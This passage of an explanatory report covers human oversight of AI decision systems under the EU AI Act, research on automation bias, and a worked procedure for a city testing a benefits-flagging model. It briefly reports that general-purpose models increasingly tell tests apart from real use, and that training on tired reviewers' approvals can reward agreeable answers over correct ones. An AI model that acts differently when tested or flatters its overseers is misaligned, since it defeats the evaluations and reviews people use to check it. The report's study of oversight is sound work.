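- intervene, or stop the system safely

The fifth paragraph adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that searches crowds for wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum if legislators consider it disproportionate. A false match in those areas can still lead to arrest or deportation.

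Article 14 requires a system's supplier to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but it does not require anyone to measure the bias or keep it below a limit. Awareness has a poor record as a safeguard. The students in Skitka's flight experiment knew that their aid could fail but still followed most of its false instructions.

### Who has to do what

The Act divides human oversight between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider can build safeguards into the software, such as a stop button, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second review. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. VDE, a German engineering association, lists further duties for deployers, including making sure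 the input data suit the system's purpose and suspending the system if risks or malfunctions appear.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the Act for making the provider responsible for awareness of automation bias, when the bias also depends on the workplace. A supplier of benefits software can put a warning in the manual, but it can't stop a welfare office from giving caseworkers more files than they have time to read. They want technical standards to draw on research into automation bias, and they want deployers to share the responsibility.

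Before public bodies use most of the listed systems, they must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and describe how they will carry out human oversight. They do not have to show that this oversight catches errors.

### The new dates and the missing standards

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators said the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation also weakened a general duty to train staff, so organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee any particular level. A separate requirement still obliges them to use competent overseers.

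Systems already in use get more time. If a private company's system is on the market before the start date, the rules apply only after a significant change to its design. A bank could therefore use an unchanged credit-scoring system indefinitely without coming under Article 14. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so a welfare office that adopts a model in November 2027 has almost three years before the duty applies. The Commission can also limit Article 14 for AI in regulated products where other EU law already gives equal protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify these cases.

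Technical standards are supposed to turn the Act's general phrases into specifications that a provider can follow, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Once the EU has recognised a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC planned to have the AI standards ready by the end of 2026, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). On 19 October, the Commission announced the recognition of the first standard, which covers quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

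Public comments on the draft standard on human oversight closed on 7 October. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. A required test would go beyond the wording of Article 14, but its value depends on what counts as passing. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that "effective" oversight is hard to define, as is a sufficient understanding of a system's limits by its overseers.

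Deciding how many errors an overseer may miss is partly political, but standards committees are not elected. On 27 November, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the committees' work on AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such rules can do harm. Green examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some stressed that officials may depart from a model's advice, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. The argument has three steps:

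1. The available evidence suggests that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. They often fail to notice a model's errors, and they override good advice as well as bad.
2. The policies therefore give false reassurance. A government can adopt a faulty or controversial model that it might otherwise have rejected, because a person will supposedly correct it.
3. When the model causes harm, the blame falls on the official who approved the result, while the supplier and the managers who chose the model avoid responsibility.

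Green proposed moving the main check to before adoption. An agency would first have to justify using a model at all and present evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the model only with democratic approval. Amsterdam's pilot came close to meeting the requirement for justification and evidence, but not the one for public review and approval, because councillors learned of the pilot too late to debate it.

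A defender of oversight can reply that people catch errors when they have time, authority and independent information. For example, the call screeners in Allegheny County could open the original records, and they corrected many scores that were too low. Sarah Sterz and colleagues wrote in 2024 that effective oversight requires overseers to have the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, control over their own attention and behaviour, and the intention to do the job properly.

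Article 14 addresses the first two of these conditions better than the others. It requires that overseers be able to override the system and interpret its output, but this does not guarantee them a source of information other than the system. It also does not limit their caseload or prevent managers from rewarding speed. The commanders who bypassed warnings before the Minab strike reportedly had both the authority and the information, but wanted to supply targets quickly.

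The reply shows that oversight can work, but not that it will work in a particular office. Green's demand for evidence is therefore reasonable, even if Green is too pessimistic about people. But a public body that waits for evidence goes without a model that might help. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for governments, which may lock in ineffective measures if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. A trial can resolve this dilemma for a single model, as the Swedish trial did for breast screening. But Bengio and colleagues also report that it has become more common for general-purpose models to distinguish tests from real use, so a public body would need evidence from the model's daily work as well as from a test before adoption.

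### Confidence scores and explanations

Showing people how confident a system is in each recommendation should help them decide when to rely on it. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested this with 184 people who solved logic puzzles with an AI's help. When the confidence scores were well calibrated, accuracy rose by 20% (95% confidence interval 18% to 23%). When they were badly calibrated, it rose by only 2% (0% to 4%). People tended to accept high-confidence advice even when it was wrong, and misleadingly low confidence led them to reject good advice.

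The benefit therefore depends on whether the scores are calibrated for the cases at hand. If a supplier calibrates a system in one city, the scores may be wrong in another where people's circumstances differ. An office can check this by grouping its own cases by score. Among 200 recommendations with a stated confidence of 90%, about 180 should be right. If only 140 are, the office should correct the scores or hide them, because staff will trust those recommendations too much.

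Explanations are a less reliable remedy. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and X-rays. The clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own. A good AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations highlighted parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. With the biased model, these parts were often irrelevant to the diagnosis, but many clinicians followed the model's advice anyway.

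Explanations work better when they make an answer easy to check. In five experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, 731 people tried to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. They relied less on wrong advice when checking the explanation took little effort compared with solving the maze, and when a correct answer earned them more money. The first finding supports Sánchez's suggestion that radiologists can use AI well because a marked spot on a mammogram is quick to inspect. A link to the payslip that raised a welfare score would probably help a caseworker more than a chart of the model's 15 variables.

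Giulia Romeo and Daniela Conti reached a similar conclusion in 2025 after reviewing 35 studies of automation bias. Explanations often made a system more acceptable without making people's decisions more accurate, and complicated explanations could increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced staff. Romeo and Conti thought that getting people to verify the advice themselves was more promising.

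### Warnings about errors

A warning that a model makes mistakes is easy to give, but it does not show which recommendations are wrong. The person in the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no cases ended with 75 right answers. Suppose a warning makes the person ten percentage points less likely to change an answer, whatever the advice. After good advice they correct 8.8 of 22 errors instead of 11, and after bad advice they keep 7.2 of 12 right answers instead of 6. The score falls to 74. A general warning helps only if the model is wrong in most of the cases where it disagrees with the person, and then the office probably should not be using the model.

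Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach found in 2019 that people's willingness to adopt a model's predictions depended on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed. An overseer who reads that a system has a 10% error rate but notices no mistakes for months may stop taking the figure seriously. The unfinished trial with doctors in Pakistan combines a general accuracy figure with a signal for each case, which could reduce this problem if the signal is accurate.

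### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the model's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021, along with two other ways to slow people down: a delay before the advice appeared and a button people had to press to see it. Their 199 participants chose ingredients to make meals healthier. Taken together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, and people who enjoy demanding thought benefited most. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so an office that chose its software by staff satisfaction might reject the safer version.

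Deciding first also makes people less willing to accept good advice. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who first recorded their own findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer over the task, which removes one common objection. But when they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The study was too small to estimate these effects precisely. Deciding first should help most where overseers are good at the task and the model's errors are serious.

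Small details of the work can matter as much as these designs. In an experiment with 2,784 people, Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) found that participants accepted more wrong AI suggestions if they had to supply a correction whenever they reported an error. An office that requires a written reason for every override but none for agreement creates the same incentive. Participants' attitudes to AI mattered even more, and those who were sceptical found errors more reliably. A 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus* found that graders corrected advice differently when it was labelled as coming from AI. An office that tests its overseers should therefore use the same labels, forms and time limits that they will have at work.

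### Overseeing AI agents

Most of these experiments involve one recommendation and one decision. AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files or making payments, with little human direction. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that an agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than a person can review them. It also asks for approval repeatedly, so people get tired and start approving without reading. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do. They also get less practice at finding evidence and solving problems themselves, so they become less able to recognise errors. Mitchell and colleagues add that companies may train later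 versions of an agent on these approvals. If tired people approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, the training will favour such summaries, and later overseers will find even less to question.

The evidence is strongest for the first part of the argument, since complacency and overload are well documented, and weaker for a loss of skill. On skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on people's accounts of their own work and on early measurements of brain activity in people writing essays, while the colonoscopy studies showed little sign of a lasting loss. The training loop is a plausible risk, but Mitchell and colleagues have not tested it.

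Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. Another objection is that better logs and explanations will solve the problem, but they reply that a tired person will not read those either. A third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that current systems are not yet aligned well enough for that, and that training on people's preferences can reward agreeable answers over correct ones.

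*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises a more basic difficulty. A stop button or an undo function may not help if an agent has already done something irreversible, and close supervision can be so burdensome that the agent is no longer worth using. A partial answer is to ask for approval less often. If an agent takes 300 actions in ten minutes, a person who must approve them all has two seconds for each. If software pauses only the ten irreversible actions for approval, the person has a minute for each and can review the rest later as a batch. This works only if the software correctly identifies which actions are irreversible.

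Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several such measures, including limits on what an agent may do alone, regular work without AI, and rotation between tasks. They say the person who approves an action should not benefit from it. They also suggest planting known errors and giving overseers who miss them a break or more training. They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results to judge staff.

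### How a public body could decide how far to trust a model

Suppose a city is considering a model that flags housing benefit applications likely to contain a mistake. The following procedure uses invented figures.

The city first specifies that a caseworker will use the flag to decide whether to phone the applicant before the first payment. It defines a mistake as wrong information that would change the payment by more than €50 a month in either direction, so the model should also find people who have claimed too little. The city also decides, as Amsterdam did, how to compare errors between groups of applicants.

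It then sets a baseline. The simplest baseline assumes that no application contains a mistake, which is right in 65% of cases. A better one is a rule caseworkers already know, such as phoning everyone who changed jobs in the past year, which is right in 70%. The model has to beat this rule by enough to justify its cost.

Next, the city tests the model on 400 recent local applications that the supplier has never seen. It picks them at random because previously investigated applications would include too many suspicious cases. Experienced staff who do not know the model's answers check every application in full. The model is right on 312 (78%) and the rule on 280, so the model makes about a quarter fewer errors (88 instead of 120). The city counts missed mistakes and false alarms separately, since they harm applicants in different ways.

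Caseworkers then judge the same applications, first alone and then with the model's advice, under their normal time limits:

| | Model right (312) | Model wrong (88) |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker right at first (288) | 240, and keeps all 240 | 48, and switches to the wrong answer in 18 |
| Caseworker wrong at first (112) | 72, and switches to the right answer in 45 | 40, and stays wrong in all 40 |
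| Right in the end (315) | 285 | 30 |

The advice led caseworkers to correct 45 wrong answers and abandon 18 right ones, a net gain of 27 right answers. The caseworkers benefit from the model, but with its help they get only three more answers right than the model alone. That difference could easily be luck, so the city can't yet claim that they are an effective check on the model. The 18 abandoned answers were 38% of the 48 that caseworkers had right before seeing the advice, and with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 52%. The city could try showing calibrated confidence scores or the relevant payslip, then repeat the test with new applications.

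The figures do not show why the errors happen. Staff should read the 40 applications that both the caseworker and the model got wrong, and the 30 in which a caseworker rightly disagreed with the model. They should also talk to applicants, advice centres and people who have complained. They might learn, for example, that people with weekly wages misunderstand a question about monthly income. Rewriting the question would then prevent many mistakes without a model. The city would have to test the model again, because the remaining mistakes would be different.

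If the model still looks useful, the city sets limits on its use. A flag can lead to a phone call, but not to a fraud investigation or a delayed payment. The city doesn't use the model for groups with too few test cases, such as applicants under 21. Caseworkers can override the model without a manager's permission, and they explain a random sample of all their decisions, so that disagreeing with it takes no more work than agreeing. They handle one application in 20 without the model, which keeps them in practice and gives the city a comparison.

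The last part is a stopping rule. Every quarter, staff fully check 200 applications chosen at random, whether or not the model flagged them. If the model performs as it did in the test, it should be wrong on about 44, and the simple rule on about 60. The city could suspend the model whenever it makes 57 or more errors. A model that still performs as tested would then have about a 2% chance of suspension each quarter, and one no better than the simple rule about a 70% chance. With a lower limit, a failing model would be caught sooner, but a good one would also be suspended more often. The city should also suspend the model if harmful switches outnumber helpful ones. Before caseworkers see any flags, elected councillors should approve these limits in public and appoint someone outside the project team who can switch the model off.
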